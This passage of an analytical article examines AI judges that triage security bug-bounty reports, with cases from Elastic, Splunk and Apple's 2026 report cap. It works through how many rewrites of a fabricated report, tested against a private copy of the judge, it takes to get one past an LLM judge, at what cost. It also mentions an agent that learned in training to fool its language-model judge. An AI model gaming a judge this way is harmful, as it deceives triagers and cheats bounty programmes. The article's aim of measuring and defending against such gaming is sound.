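The general defense is to treat everything in a report as evidence, never as an instruction, and to limit what the model can do if it follows an instruction anyway. Elastic's model can't message reporters, approve payments or reach the credentials for Elastic's HackerOne account. It only writes an analysis, which other software posts as an internal comment. Code from reports runs on a separate machine that has no access to the archive of past reports.

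Elastic also prevents reports from changing the system's rules over time, by fixing the rules before each run and not feeding verdicts back into them. But the company wants to add such feedback so that the system can learn from its mistakes. That could make the system more accurate, but it could also let reporters slowly influence it, for example by sending many borderline reports of one type until its acceptance rate shifts. Splunk allows feedback, but a person reviews each lesson before it enters the rules.

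None of this stops a report that is simply persuasive. It gives no instructions and breaks no rules, but its claims suit the way the model judges. An operator can look for such a report by trying many versions on a private copy of the judge. As an invented example, suppose the judge gives each report a score and accepts anything above 60. Different versions of the same fabricated report score 40 on average, with a standard deviation of 10. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a single version has a 2.3% chance of passing. With n independent versions, the chance that at least one passes is

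1 − (1 − 0.023)ⁿ,

or about 21% for ten versions and 90% for 100. The best of 100 would score about 65 on average, 25 points above a typical version, although the flaw would be no more real.

At ten cents per version and Elastic's cost for an analysis, 100 attempts would cost roughly $60 to $125. That could be worthwhile for a $1,000 bounty if no person or test checked the judge's decision. Submission limits wouldn't help, because the programme would receive only one report. But the operator's copy of the judge would differ from the real one, and rewrites of the same claim tend to fail for the same reasons, so 90% is probably too high. Training could work better than random rewriting, since the agent in *Gaia2* learned to fool its language-model judge through training.

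Elastic's 85% doesn't measure resistance to this, because the people who wrote those past reports weren't trying to satisfy its judge. The company could measure it by having an agent rewrite reports known to be false to satisfy the judge, then comparing how many are accepted before and after. Any newly accepted report would still be false, so its higher score wouldn't reflect better quality.

### The macOS report that Apple's limit blocked

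Stricter judges waste less time on false reports, but they also turn away more real ones. A macOS flaw that went unreported seems to show the danger in a case from the summer of 2026, which TechRadar's *A potentially dangerous macOS security flaw went unreported* (2026) attributes to a flood of AI-written reports at Apple.

In June, Apple introduced a cap on security bug reports and a 30-day waiting period, with the option to request a higher quota, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple caps security bug reports amid surge in AI-generated findings*. The Italian company Bynario then used an OpenAI model to find more than 50 potential macOS flaws in three weeks. One was in Screen Sharing, which lets someone control a Mac remotely. *AI Bug Report Slop Floods Apple And Hides A $200K MacOS Flaw* (Leong, 2026) gives its estimated black-market value as $100,000 to $200,000. Bynario couldn't submit the report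 because it had already reached the cap.

Apple initiated contact with Bynario and fixed the flaw on July 27. No triager had rejected this report or lost it in a queue. Calif's *No Country for Old Passwords* lists the flaw as reported by Bynario, presumably because Apple received the details after making contact. Exploiting the flaw also required a separate Screen Sharing password, so an attacker couldn't use it against every Mac.

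A second flaw in the same feature could be exploited without a valid password, and it did lead to harm. Apple fixed it on August 6 and credited Bynario, though the report that the cap had blocked was a different one. Six days later, the Dutch national cyber security centre reported that attackers were using the flaw. In every case the centre knew of, they had taken full control of the Mac and installed software to mine cryptocurrency. The patch may also have helped attackers. *The macOS Screen Sharing flaw took an AI four hours to crack* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the security firm Calif used an AI agent to build a working attack by comparing the software before and after the fix.

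Fitzl's *Inside the screensharingd bugs* describes a third flaw, another way in without a password, which the researcher Pedro Vilaça had found but not reported to Apple. The July update removed it. Vilaça believes this was a side effect of fixing a different bug, which Apple had described only as a way to make the service stop responding. A triager who dismissed that bug as minor might have left the far more serious one in place.

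### Weighing missed flaws against wasted hours

If q is the chance that a report is real, L the loss from rejecting a real one and T the cost of investigating, an investigation is worthwhile when

q·L > T.

If an engineer's time costs $150 an hour, it is worth spending an hour investigating a reported flaw that could cost $10,000 when the report has more than a 1.5% chance of being real. For a $100,000 loss, the threshold falls to 0.15%. By this measure, programmes should investigate many reports that are almost certainly false.

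The number of engineers limits how many reports can be triaged. At Elastic's estimate of triage time, the 20–40 reports a week described in Adventures in Nodeland would take one person 10 to 40 hours. That person has to choose which to read first, and improving the order is often the easiest way to reduce wrong rejections. HackerOne prioritizes critical reports, and Lee says it validated 92% of new critical reports within 24 hours in October. But if the order depends on reporters' own severity ratings, it rewards those who exaggerate.

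Apple capped the number of reports per researcher, so Bynario's 51st report had no chance, however serious it was. Apple could let researchers who reach the limit withdraw a minor report to make room for a serious one. This would keep Apple's workload the same and make researchers rank their own findings.

Splunk's system guards against wrong rejections by dismissing a report only with positive proof, for example that a duplicate has the same root cause as the original. Without such proof, the case stays open for a person to review. A dishonest reporter could exploit this by making claims that are hard to disprove, so the rule works best when the programme can also demand a working attack.

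Programmes also need to know how many real flaws they reject. Elastic's system rejects about 70% of reports at the analysis stage, or roughly 970 of the 1,390 it would have seen if HackerOne's filter had let them all through. A person reviews each rejection but already has the AI's reasons for it, which may discourage a fresh look. Elastic could have engineers investigate 100 random rejections without seeing the AI's verdict, which would take 50 to 100 hours. If none proved real, Elastic could be 95% confident that real flaws made up less than about 3% of its rejections. That would still allow up to 29 missed flaws among the 970, so rare but serious mistakes are hard to rule out.

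### What still works when an agent writes the report

Product knowledge helps judges catch invalid reports from AI agents as well as from people, because whether a feature is intended doesn't depend on who reports it. Splunk argues that improving the underlying model can't replace this knowledge. Elastic found that using the acceptance rate for each type of flaw improved its accuracy more than any other change, and GPT-5 improved similarly when it could consult past decisions. These rates and decisions have to stay current, though, because better agents may write reliable reports of a type that people nearly always got wrong. A judge relying on the old record would then reject real flaws.

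An agent can also learn the product's rules from public documentation and disclosed reports, then tailor its claims to those rules, so the triager still has to check each claim.

Independent assessment also works for reports from AI agents, for the same reason. A triager who scores the flaw before seeing the claimed severity can't anchor on it, whether a person or an AI agent chose it. Programmes could go further than Elastic and give the second judge only the version, the configuration and the steps to reproduce the attack, without the reporter's argument or reputation. This would remove useful context, so the judge would need a way to ask questions.

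Good writing is no longer much evidence of a good report. Zheng and colleagues cite earlier research that found open-source maintainers' decisions depended partly on a report's quality and on whether it included a proof of concept. That was reasonable when a clear, detailed report took hours to write and usually came from someone who understood the flaw. Now, as pwnii warns, an unsupervised assistant will fill gaps in the evidence with plausible text. A triager who gives credit for detail will often reward details the model made up.
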